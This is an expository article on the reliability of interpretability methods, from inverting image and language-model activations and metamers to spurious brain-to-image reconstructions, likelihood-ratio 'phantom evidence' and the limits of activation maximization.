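Each of these calculations compares only the explanations that someone thought to list, so the winner may just be the least bad of them. Philosophers call this problem "the best of a bad lot." In one experiment that Weiskopf describes, a decoder separated painful from non-painful conditions with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 13, which counts as strong evidence. But the non-painful stimuli were warm, so we can't tell from the ratio alone whether the decoder would distinguish pain from nausea or fear.

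For language models, the list contains only the concepts that the person or model writing the labels proposes. Anthropic's monitoring began with features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception and distress, and staff then added features they had noticed in individual transcripts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that a description that predicts one feature's activations may also fit unrelated features. It recommends checking whether a description distinguishes a feature from its neighbors.

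Reverse inference can also suggest concepts to add to the list. In 2011, Poldrack wrote that it can be very useful for generating new hypotheses, and Calzavarini and Cevolani defend this "weak" use even when the evidence would not justify accepting a conclusion. They describe a study that associated one part of the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement, with long-term memory, imagining objects and deception. No existing term covered all of these, so the researchers proposed a new one, "sequential processing", for later experiments to test. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are similarly useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, even though two large evaluations had found that they did no better than simple methods at detecting known concepts or steering models with them.

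## How many inputs fit the same activation, and what selects one?

A method that reconstructs an input from a whole activation doesn't need a list of concepts, but it has to choose among the many inputs that may fit the activation.

The mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. Otherwise the problem is ill-posed, and inverting a network can fail all three conditions. An activation recorded from a real input has at least one solution, but an activation that a researcher has edited may have none. For example, if a layer replaces negative values with zero, no input can make it produce a −1. The same layer turns both −1 and −5 into zero, so the solution may not be unique. If the network multiplies some property of the input by 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the activation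 becomes an error of 10 in the reconstructed input, so the solution is unstable.

### One feature, many inputs

Suppose an input has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a feature computes 2x₁ + x₂. If the feature's value is 4, every input on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 fits that value. A reconstruction method needs another rule, called a prior, to choose one of them.

| Rule | Input it selects |
|---|---|
| Shortest, with the smallest x₁² + x₂² | (1.6, 0.8) |
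| Smallest sum of absolute values | (2, 0) |
| Nearest to an initial guess of (0, 3) | (0.4, 3.2) |

All three inputs give the feature a value of 4. Someone who saw only (2, 0) might conclude that the second pixel doesn't matter, while (0.4, 3.2) suggests that it matters most.

These solutions differ only by multiples of (1, −2). Raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 2 changes the feature by 2 − 2 = 0. The changes that have no effect on the feature make up its null space. Each solution is (1.6, 0.8) plus a multiple of (1, −2). For example, (0.4, 3.2) = (1.6, 0.8) − 1.2 × (1, −2). The feature's value determines (1.6, 0.8), and the prior determines the multiple.

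A second feature can remove the null space and still leave the problem unstable. Suppose the second feature computes 2x₁ + 1.01x₂ and has the value 4.008. The only solution is then (1.6, 0.8), but an error that raises the second value by 0.01 changes the solution to (1.1, 1.8). In practice, researchers therefore have to treat directions that barely affect the activation as part of the null space.

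In real image networks, the input can vary in far more ways while the activations stay nearly the same. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, takes color images of 227 × 227 pixels, which is 154,587 numbers at three per pixel, and its last layer has 1,000 units. Any photograph therefore has at least 153,587 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the last layer almost exactly the same.

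### Matching an activation with a penalty

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for the image x that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Here Φ₀ is the activation to invert, Φ(x) is the activation that image x produces, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step. One part of the penalty keeps pixel values in a normal range, and another sums the squared differences between neighboring pixels, which favors smooth images.

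They applied this to every layer of a version of AlexNet, using 100 photographs. The first few layers gave back nearly the original photograph. Reconstructions from the middle layers were still photographic but increasingly fuzzy. Those from the late layers were collages of parts similar to those in the original. From the last layers, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the network gradually becomes invariant to such differences.

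However, the smoothness penalty also increased across layers, from 0.5 for the earliest to 5 for the middle ones and 50 for the last. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose these values partly by looking at the pictures. Some of the increasing fuzziness must therefore come from the stronger penalty. At strength 0.5, the last layer's reconstructions matched their target activations better, with an average error of 5.3% compared with 8.5% at strength 50. But Mahendran and Vedaldi report that images made with a much weaker penalty barely resemble natural ones.

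In the two-pixel example, minimizing (2x₁ + x₂ − 4)² + x₁² + x₂² gives about (1.33, 0.67), where the feature's value is 3.33 instead of 4. The match gets worse because the penalty that singles out one input also moves the result away from every exact solution.

### One average or many samples

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict the original photograph from an activation with the least squared error. Its ideal output is therefore the average of all natural images that produce the activation, weighted by how common they are. Blur in this average indicates which details of the photograph the activation does not determine.

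The second network learns its prior from its training photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox also used this approach to invert older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from grayscale pictures, and the reconstructions came out in color. Grass and sky were often the right color, other areas stayed gray, and a few colors were wrong. The descriptions contained no color information, so the color must have come from the learned prior.

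Dosovitskiy and Brox found that color and rough position survive even in AlexNet's last layer, although both are lost in Mahendran and Vedaldi's late-layer images. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue, they could still recover the new color from the last layer, which a prior about apples could not explain. Most of the information about the image was in the many small class probabilities, not in the top five predictions. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search probably lost the color because an image with the wrong colors can still match the activation closely.

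An average can also be misleading. If a feature computes x² and its value is 4, then x is 2 or −2. The average of these is 0, which gives a feature value of 0 instead of 4. A viewer also can't tell whether a gray patch in an average image means that the original was gray there or that it could have been any color.

In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) instead trained a model that generates many images for the same activation. For a classifier of small photographs, images generated from first-layer activations were almost indistinguishable from the original. Those from the third layer kept the colors and general structure but varied much more in detail. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the generated images stayed similar right up to the output, so a network can classify well without discarding much information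 about its input.

Nash and colleagues also estimated how much information about the input each layer keeps. By this measure, the largest loss was between the first and second layers, even though the visible variety among samples increased most in later layers. So how different the samples look is only a rough guide to how much information has been lost.

Samples can show which information an activation keeps in language models too. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) trained a decoder to generate texts from an activation, then ran each text through the original model and kept those whose activations were within a chosen distance of the target. In one experiment, a small model had to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. For a string with three g's, the texts that fit the activation after the first layer also had three g's. In the next layer, at the position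 where the model produces its answer, the texts still had a count of three, but the letter could also be c or m, so the activation kept the count but mostly lost the letter's identity.

The original string alone could not have shown this, because it contains both the letter and the count. Comparing many inputs that fit the activation shows which properties they share, and those are the properties the activation determines. Huang and colleagues then used interventions to confirm how the count reaches the answer.

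Their results still depend on the chosen distance and on the decoder. A larger distance admits more texts, which makes the activation seem less specific. The team adjusted the distance until the texts showed coherent concepts. If the decoder never writes some kinds of text that fit, the activation will seem to carry more information than it does. The team checked for this in one task by listing possible inputs directly.

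### Errors the data could have corrected

Medical imaging has a precise way to separate what the data determined from what the prior added. A magnetic resonance scan may, to save time, take too few measurements to determine the image, and software fills in the rest. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) divides the resulting errors into two parts.

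In the two-pixel example, suppose the true input is (1, 2) and a method returns (2.5, 0). The total error is (1.5, −2), which splits into

(1.5, −2) = (0.4, 0.2) + (1.1, −2.2)

The first part arises because (2.5, 0) gives the feature a value of 5 instead of 4. Anyone who has the measurement can find and correct this part without knowing the true input. The second part is 1.1 times (1, −2), which lies in the null space, so no check against the measurement can reveal it. A null-space hallucination map shows this second part for every pixel, but computing the map requires the true image.

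Bhadra and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains, then simulated scans that took only a third of the usual measurements. On other adult brains, the network hallucinated visibly less than two methods that used no training images. On children's brains, it was only about as good as those methods, and it added false structures. Their hallucination maps separated hallucinations from other errors. In one adult scan, all three methods produced the same false structure, but it didn't appear in the maps because it came from errors in the measurements.

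In *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, Sampson and Melchior (2023) look for likely hallucinations without knowing the true image. They give each pixel a score that compares how strongly the data and the prior constrain its value. When they deleted the right half of a galaxy image and reconstructed the image, the score marked most of that half as depending mainly on the prior.

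They also point out that the spread of the solutions doesn't show where the information came from. In the two-pixel example, a prior tightly concentrated around (0, 3) would put every sample near (0.4, 3.2), even though the feature's value doesn't determine where on the line the input lies. A score for each pixel can also miss this, because the feature responds to a change in either pixel alone and ignores only the combined change (1, −2).

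Researchers could make similar maps for a neural network. They know the exact function from input to activation and usually have the original input, which a doctor lacks. But a network is nonlinear, so its null space changes from one input to the next. They would have to calculate it from the network's derivatives around each input, and the result would hold only for small changes to that input. They would also need to decide how small an effect counts as invisible, and a later layer might amplify a difference that looks negligible in the layer under study.

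### Inputs that only the model treats as equivalent

All these priors favor inputs that look natural, but a network may respond the same way to inputs that don't. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such inputs. Metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activation as a natural input at some stage of a model.

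The search was similar to Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but deliberately had no penalty on unnatural images. The team accepted a result only if its activation matched the target far more closely than the activations of random pairs of training examples matched each other, and if the model put both inputs in the same class. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision models in the first experiments, people recognized fewer metamers when the matched activation came from a later stage, and were near chance at the latest stages. Many of those images looked like noise, but the models classified them as reliably as the original photographs. Two speech-recognition models gave similar results, with metamers that sounded like noise.

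Each stage of these models receives only the output of earlier stages, so if two inputs match at one stage, they also match at every later one. Apart from small errors in the match, later stages respond to the noise and the photograph in the same way, so the model is invariant to differences that people need to recognize the object.

The photograph and the noise image produce the same activation, so the activation does not mean one more than the other, and the match does not show that the model "sees" noise when it processes the photograph. Feather and colleagues also added a smoothness penalty, which made metamers easier to recognize, though still much harder than natural images. Such a prior can make a network's invariances look more human than they are.

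Many of these invariances are specific to one network. Other models also usually failed to recognize a standard model's late-stage metamers. Training a model on images altered to fool it made its metamers more recognizable to both people and other models. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognizable even for late layers. Recognizing objects evidently doesn't require a model to respond the same way to photographs and noise.

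A metamer is also only one of many images that fit the same activation, and the search method affects which ones are found. The method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) finds images that preserve a network's response but lie much further from the original than metamers do. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized these images far more often than they recognized metamers. Metamers therefore show that unrecognizable images can produce the same activation, but not how typical such images are.

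### Recovering text exactly

Text behaves differently because it is made of discrete tokens. If x₁ and x₂ can each be only 0 or 1, the feature 2x₁ + x₂ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four possible inputs. Each value identifies one input, even though the feature is the same as before.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a similar result for standard language models, that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore do so with probability one, and training by gradient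 descent preserves this. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with matching activations.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt one token at a time. Once it has the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the recorded activation. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 without an error, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the activations at every position. The last activation alone is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for using it to future work. The task is harder still with only the model's output scores. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from these scores.

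Recovery also has to tolerate small errors in the activations. SIPIT is guaranteed to recover the input if the error in each activation is less than half the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two test prompts with identical activations, either at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits made some prompts' activations identical, mostly in deeper layers.

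### When to trust a reconstruction

If the map is nearly one-to-one, researchers can check a reconstruction without the original input. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, rising to 97.5% with more search steps and more candidate tokens. They then ran each recovered text through the model. Correct texts reproduced the recorded activations almost perfectly, while for texts containing a mistake, the total error by the end of the prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger.

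The same check is worth running on images, because a convincing picture can fail it. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) used an image generator as the prior. When the generator received only activations averaged over the whole image, it still produced natural-looking pictures, but their detailed activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.18 with those of the originals. Passing the check is less conclusive for images than for text, however, because a metamer would also pass. Researchers therefore need to state the prior and show how much the compatible inputs vary, preferably under more than one prior, because the activation does not determine details that change with the prior.

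Even if we reconstruct a model's input perfectly, we learn little about what the model does with it. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also covers networks with random weights, so exact recovery should be possible from a model that has learned nothing. In principle, the letter g should also be recoverable from the counting model's final activation, although changing the letter hardly affects that activation. We learn more about this model from the texts that nearly fit the activation than from the one that fits exactly, because the near fits show that the model kept the count and mostly dropped the letter.

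## Why can a reconstruction look right when the signal contributed little?

Researchers can check an image reconstructed from a network's activation by running it through the network again. They can't check a reconstruction from a person's brain activity this way, because nobody knows the exact function from an image to brain activity, so they can only compare it with the picture the person saw. Recent reconstructions from brain scans often look like good photographs of roughly the right scene, because the last step is an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which produces a good-looking photograph from almost any input.

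### From a brain scan to a picture

A person looks at images while functional MRI records activity in thousands of voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. A translator, often a linear regression, then converts the voxel values into latent features, which are numbers that an artificial network uses to describe an image. Finally, a generator turns the features into a picture:

brain activity → latent features → image

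The translator has to learn from brain data, which are expensive to collect. The generator has already learned from a vast number of images what photographs look like.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested three such methods in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024). Two of them, Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Brain-Diffuser, use a text-to-image generator and features from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The third, iCNN, is an older method from the same laboratory as the critique. It predicts activations in an image classifier and searches for an image that reproduces them, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did.

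The original tests of the two text-guided methods used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has up to 30,000 recordings per person. There, Brain-Diffuser's pictures captured most of the layout and content of the photographs people had seen. Shirakawa and colleagues then tried Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test photographs come from different categories than its training photographs. The pictures still looked realistic but resembled the test photographs much less. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the text-guided methods produced realistic scenes. iCNN's pictures were faithful on both datasets.

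The Natural Scenes Dataset has little variety for its size. The CLIP features of its captions form about 40 clusters, each of which can be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test images fall into the same clusters as the training images, and some closely match a training image in layout as well as content. The translator worked mostly as a classifier for the kinds of scene in its training data. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster from that data, the translator often assigned none of that cluster's test images to the right cluster.

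### Why the translator stays within its training set

A linear translator that uses the same voxels for every latent feature can only predict weighted sums of the features it saw in training:

prediction = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + m₃y₃ + …

Here each y is the list of latent features for one training image, and the brain activity determines the weights m. Suppose three features measure how much an image looks like an animal, a vehicle and a geometric shape. If the training images are all animals (1, 0, 0) or vehicles (0, 1, 0), every prediction has the form (m₁, m₂, 0). When the person looks at a circle, which is (0, 0, 1), the closest possible prediction is (0, 0, 0). Any noise in the scan will push the prediction toward an animal or a vehicle, and the generator will draw one.

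Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) shows that a small training set can cause it even without clusters. With 1,200 training images, predictions can vary in at most 1,200 dimensions, and there are usually far more latent features. The team calculated the best prediction any such translator could make, a calculation that requires no brain data. Even with all 1,200 images, the error of this best prediction made up most of the real translator's error, so cleaner brain recordings alone would not have helped much.

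The translator can overcome this limit if each latent feature depends on only a few voxels, because it can then select different voxels for each feature. The weights m then differ between features, so the predictions can fall outside the space that the training images span. More varied training data also help. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, an ordinary linear translator could identify new clusters after training on enough others. The number of training clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of latent dimensions.

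### Convincing pictures from shuffled data

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and showed the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test images, so that the brain data no longer indicated which image the person had seen. The best of the five pictures still often looked convincing.

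Choosing the best of the five pictures requires comparing them all with the correct answer, so the information in these pictures came from the selection. The generator's narrow range made a good match likely within a few attempts. Shirakawa and colleagues show selected examples rather than a success rate, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the real brain data add, but it does show that a set of good matches can arise when the brain data add nothing. The Brain-Diffuser study did not select its pictures this way.

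Numerical scores can mislead too. A common test asks whether a reconstruction is more similar to the correct image than to one other test image. Suppose the method recovers an image's category perfectly but nothing else, and the test set has k equally common categories. The other image then comes from the same category with probability 1/k, in which case the method can only guess:

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1

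This is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, although the method can't distinguish one giraffe from another.

A harder test compared the predicted features with those of the correct image and all 8,859 training images. The predicted CLIP features matched the correct image best almost 0% of the time, while the features that iCNN uses did moderately well. A translator that recovers only "giraffe on grass" will fail this test, because its prediction will match some other giraffe image in the training set better. The result therefore shows that the CLIP translator missed what was specific to each image, though it may still have recovered more general content.

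Shirakawa and colleagues also gave the generators the true latent features of the test images, as if these had been decoded perfectly from brain activity. The text-guided methods still produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, so better decoding could not have made them show what the person saw.

### How much brain signal the scores need

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much of the brain signal such methods use. They compressed the roughly 14,000 voxels of the visual areas into a short list of numbers and let the rest of the method work only from that list. For each list length, they trained the compression to give the best possible reconstructions. They also trained a version on random numbers instead of brain data to show what the generator achieves alone. To find the highest possible score, they gave the generator the true latent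 features.

The table shows their approximate results for Brain-Diffuser with a list of 50 numbers.

| Measure of similarity | Score from random numbers | Score from true features | Share of normal performance with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (overall appearance) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP (content) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

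Using random numbers alone gives more than half of the highest possible CLIP score, so a score of 0.6 means little unless the paper also reports this baseline. The 50 numbers were also partly redundant, since about 16 independent dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation.

The method can still draw on all 14,000 voxels, because each of the 50 numbers can combine them all. Even 16 dimensions can carry enough information to name one of 40 clusters, which takes only about 5 bits. But a detailed photograph contains far more than 16 dimensions can specify, so the generator has to supply the rest. Mayo and colleagues found that short lists of numbers already captured brightness, contrast and edge strength, while longer ones added information about the type of object.

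They also tested a method that reconstructs language from brain scans. In one recording, people heard about two newcomers to a Florida neighborhood who had both gone to college, one of whom had a job washing dogs. Using the full scan, the method produced fluent text about a university, a move to another state and a woman with a degree in psychology. The college and the move fit the story, but the psychology degree doesn't. A reader with only the output could not tell which details came from the brain.

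### Realism as evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, treat the problem as one of likelihood ratios. The strength of a convincing output as evidence is

P(convincing | target present) / P(convincing | target absent)

where "target present" means that the output really carries information from the thing it is supposed to show. When realistic pictures were hard to make, one was unlikely to appear without a real signal, so realism was good evidence. A modern generator raises the bottom probability almost to the level of the top one. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, the ratio is only 1.06. If the test is instead to pick the correct image out of 100, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, for a ratio of 90. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements.

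In the main example, the generator's outputs are so concentrated that it produces a convincing one by chance 1 time in 50, as if it had only 50 options. A viewer who sees a convincing output imagines that it could have been any of a million possibilities. The researchers also made 20 attempts and showed the viewer the best. A genuine output would convince the viewer 90% of the time. The last column of the table shows how likely the output is to be genuine if the viewer gave that a 10% chance before seeing it.

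| What the viewer takes into account | Chance of a convincing output without the target | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million imagined possibilities | 0.0001% | 900,000 | 99.999% |
| 50 effective possibilities | 2% | 45 | 83% |
| 50 possibilities and 20 attempts | 33% | 2.7 | 23% |

The 33% is 1 − 0.98²⁰, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between the ratio the viewer believes in and the real one "phantom evidence". The size of this gap depends on the million, which is an assumption about an impressed viewer. They acknowledge that someone who had measured chance performance properly would never have used that number. The chance of a convincing output without the target is the more useful quantity, because researchers can measure it.

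Making the picture sharper or more realistic doesn't add information about what the person saw. That information enters through the brain recording, and the picture depends only on the recording, the generator and random noise. By the data-processing inequality, the picture can't contain more information about what the person saw than the recording does. Suppose the recording reveals only that the person saw an airplane. A better generator can add clouds and an airline's colors, but it would add the same range of details whichever airplane the person had seen.

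Later processing can still preserve information that a worse method would lose, and knowledge of typical photographs can make a guess more accurate on average. The inequality also doesn't apply if information about the target enters by another route, as it did with the shuffled data, where the selection step used the original image.

### A control for imagined images

Imagined images are harder to reconstruct because the signal is weaker and nobody else can see the target. Koide-Majima and colleagues reported a major advance in 2024. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) reran the published code using only the CLIP features decoded from the brain. The resulting pictures looked very different from the targets, but still passed about 75% of pairwise comparisons when similarity was measured with CLIP features.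 When it was measured with pixel correlation, they scored near chance. The method searches for a picture that matches the decoded CLIP features, so a high CLIP score partly confirms that the search worked. This test used only ten natural images, and the critics come from the laboratory whose method the 2024 study modified.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of research on reconstructing imagined images, proposes a null-signal control that would expose such problems. Researchers run the finished method twice with the same generator and random seeds, once with brain activity from the correct trial and once with activity from a different one. They score both results against the original target. The drop in the score, which the review calls neural dependence, is the part of the score that depends on having the correct brain activity.

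The choice of replacement trial affects what the test measures. Suppose a method scores 80% where chance is 50%. If its input is replaced with brain activity from a trial with any other image, the score falls to 50%, so all 30 points above chance depend on the brain activity. If the replacement comes from a trial with another image of the same category, the score falls only to 74%, so 24 of the 30 points came from the category and only 6 from anything more specific. Using real activity from another trial also keeps the normal relations between voxels, which shuffling each voxel separately destroys.

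Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent data. They also point out that a drop in the same-category test doesn't confirm every visible detail, since a method might recover an object's position but invent its texture. They compared ten decoding studies, and none of the six that reconstructed images fully reports both versions of the control.

### What the methods do recover

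Some published experiments come close to the first version of the control. Raters saw reconstructions of the correct brain activity alongside reconstructions that the same method had made from other or random activity, and had to choose the one that matched the target. Both pictures benefit equally from the generator, so realism can't decide the choice. Zhang and colleagues compiled these results, for which chance is 50%:

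| Method | Images people saw | Images people imagined |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.6% | 52.9% |

Four of these methods clearly extract some information from brain activity. Takagi and Nishimoto's method does not differ from chance, although its best-of-five pictures looked convincing. Brain-Diffuser scores higher than iCNN, even though Shirakawa and colleagues found iCNN more faithful. Brain-Diffuser also reached 72% on simple shapes that people saw, so its translator preserves some information about images unlike its training photographs. But people saw only six shapes and six scenes, and raters may have relied on coarse properties such as brightness or layout.

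The best evidence for reconstruction beyond known categories comes from methods that build an image from separately decoded parts. In 2008, Miyawaki and colleagues trained decoders for the local contrast at each position in a 10 × 10 grid of black and white squares. The decoders were trained on only 400 random patterns, yet could reconstruct crosses and letters that were not in the training data. iCNN, trained on 1,200 photographs, could also reconstruct artificial shapes. People matched its reconstructions to the right shape 91% of the time when participants had seen the shape and 83% when they had imagined it. iCNN did not reconstruct imagined photographs well.

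### Testing other translations that use a generator

The same problem arises whenever a learned generator turns an internal signal into something people can recognize. FeatInv, for example, produces natural-looking pictures from averaged activations. A language model that describes an activation in words is also a generator, but it produces fluent text instead of realistic images.

The null-signal control is easier to run on an artificial network than on a brain. Suppose a method reconstructs a red car on a wet road. Researchers can replace the activation with one from a photograph of a blue car on a dry road and keep everything else the same. If the paint turns blue but the road stays wet, the color came from the activation and the water probably came from the generator. They must also select pictures the same way for both activations, for example by keeping the best of five, and judge both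 results against the original photograph.

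## Do images optimized for a unit show how it treats ordinary images?

Activation maximization searches for an input that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Unlike a reconstruction, the resulting image has no original to compare it with, so researchers have to test whether it reveals anything about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

### From noise to a picture

The search starts from random noise. At each step, it computes how the unit's value f would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises f:

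x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here x is the image and η sets the step size. After a few hundred steps, the image usually excites the unit much more than photographs do. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this finds only a local maximum, where no small change to the image would excite the unit more. Starting from a different image may therefore give a different result.

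With no other constraints, the result often contains fine, noisy patterns. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares them to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that fool a network. Researchers therefore add constraints, and each one contributes something to the picture:

| Constraint | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Penalty on extreme pixel values | Moderate brightness and contrast |
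| Penalty on differences between neighboring pixels | Smooth areas with little fine detail |
| Random rotation, scaling and cropping after each step | Patterns that excite the unit at slightly different angles, sizes and positions |
| Matching the statistics of real images | Textures and parts typical of photographs |
| Searching only among the outputs of an image generator | Whatever the generator has learned to draw |

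These constraints are priors, like those used to invert an activation, and they can change what we infer about a unit from a picture. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses a common smoothness penalty, total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Suppose a unit computes 3x₁ − x₂ from two neighboring pixels, where 0 is medium gray. If we subtract ½(x₁² + x₂²) to keep the values moderate, the best image is (3, −1), which matches the unit's weights. If we also subtract a smoothness penalty of ½(x₁ − x₂)², the best image becomes about (1.67, 0.33). The second pixel is now brighter than medium gray, even though brightening it lowers the unit's value.

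Newer methods are designed to produce pictures that are easier to recognize. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses the feature statistics of real images to guide the search and avoid artifacts and repeated patterns. As with reconstructions, a more realistic picture is not necessarily more informative.

### Does the network process these images like photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a sanity check for optimized images. They used units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, because each of those units stands for a known class, such as "cat". If an optimized "cat" image shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should excite many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

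The team picked ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each. In every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations from an optimized image and those from photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.20, and a cat photograph and an optimized cat image at 0.21, the optimized image scores 0.1.

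The scores were close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, an optimized cat image was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of flowers, airplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The team repeated the check with photographs from NINCO, a dataset whose classes do not appear in the network's training data, to see whether any unusual image would fail it as the optimized images did. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to photographs, so an ordinary change of subject matter can't explain the result.

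An optimized image could score poorly and still show accurately what the "cat" unit responds to, because the correlation covers every unit in a layer, including many that hardly affect the "cat" unit. For example, the image might contain only the features that the unit relies on, without the background and the rest of the animal. The check is therefore better evidence about how the network as a whole processes these images than about whether they misrepresent a particular unit. It also covers only one network and one way of making the images.

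Even an optimized image that passes the check can mislead. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs of cows all include grass. A realistic optimized image of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. They also found that someone with access to a network can make its optimized images show almost anything while hardly changing its behavior on natural images.

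### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

An optimized image shows at best where a unit's response peaks. To find out how much this reveals about other inputs, Geirhos and colleagues imagined a viewer who knows the unit's highest and lowest values across all images with pixels between 0 and 1, and which images produce them.

A viewer who knows a unit's lowest and highest activations can guess the midpoint for any ordinary image and be wrong by at most half the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for most kinds of functions, no way of interpreting the optimized images guarantees a smaller error.

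The proof uses pairs of functions with the same extremes. Suppose two units each take the value of a single pixel, x, as input. Both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. Unit A stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. Unit B rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. Tilting the flat parts slightly would make each extreme unique. At x = 0.5, A's value is 0 and B's is 1. The viewer has the same information about both units, so any prediction of the value at that point will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

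Both of these functions consist of straight pieces and never fall as x increases, so knowing those two facts wouldn't help the viewer. Knowing that a function is convex helps only a little, reducing the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The functions x and max(0, 2x − 1) are both convex and have the same extremes, but at x = 0.7 their values are 0.7 and 0.4, on opposite sides of the midpoint.

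An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, so the two extremes determine it completely. With two inputs, they may not. Consider

0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1  and  0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Both have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 1) and their highest, 1, at (1, 0). But at (1, 1), the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1.

The table shows what the viewer can reliably predict. "No" means that for nearly every function of that kind, another function has the same extremes but differs enough to make the prediction unreliable. Affine functions with several inputs have more exceptions than the other kinds.

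| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict its value, even roughly? | Can the viewer tell if it is nearer its maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its value changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
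| It only rises or only falls as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
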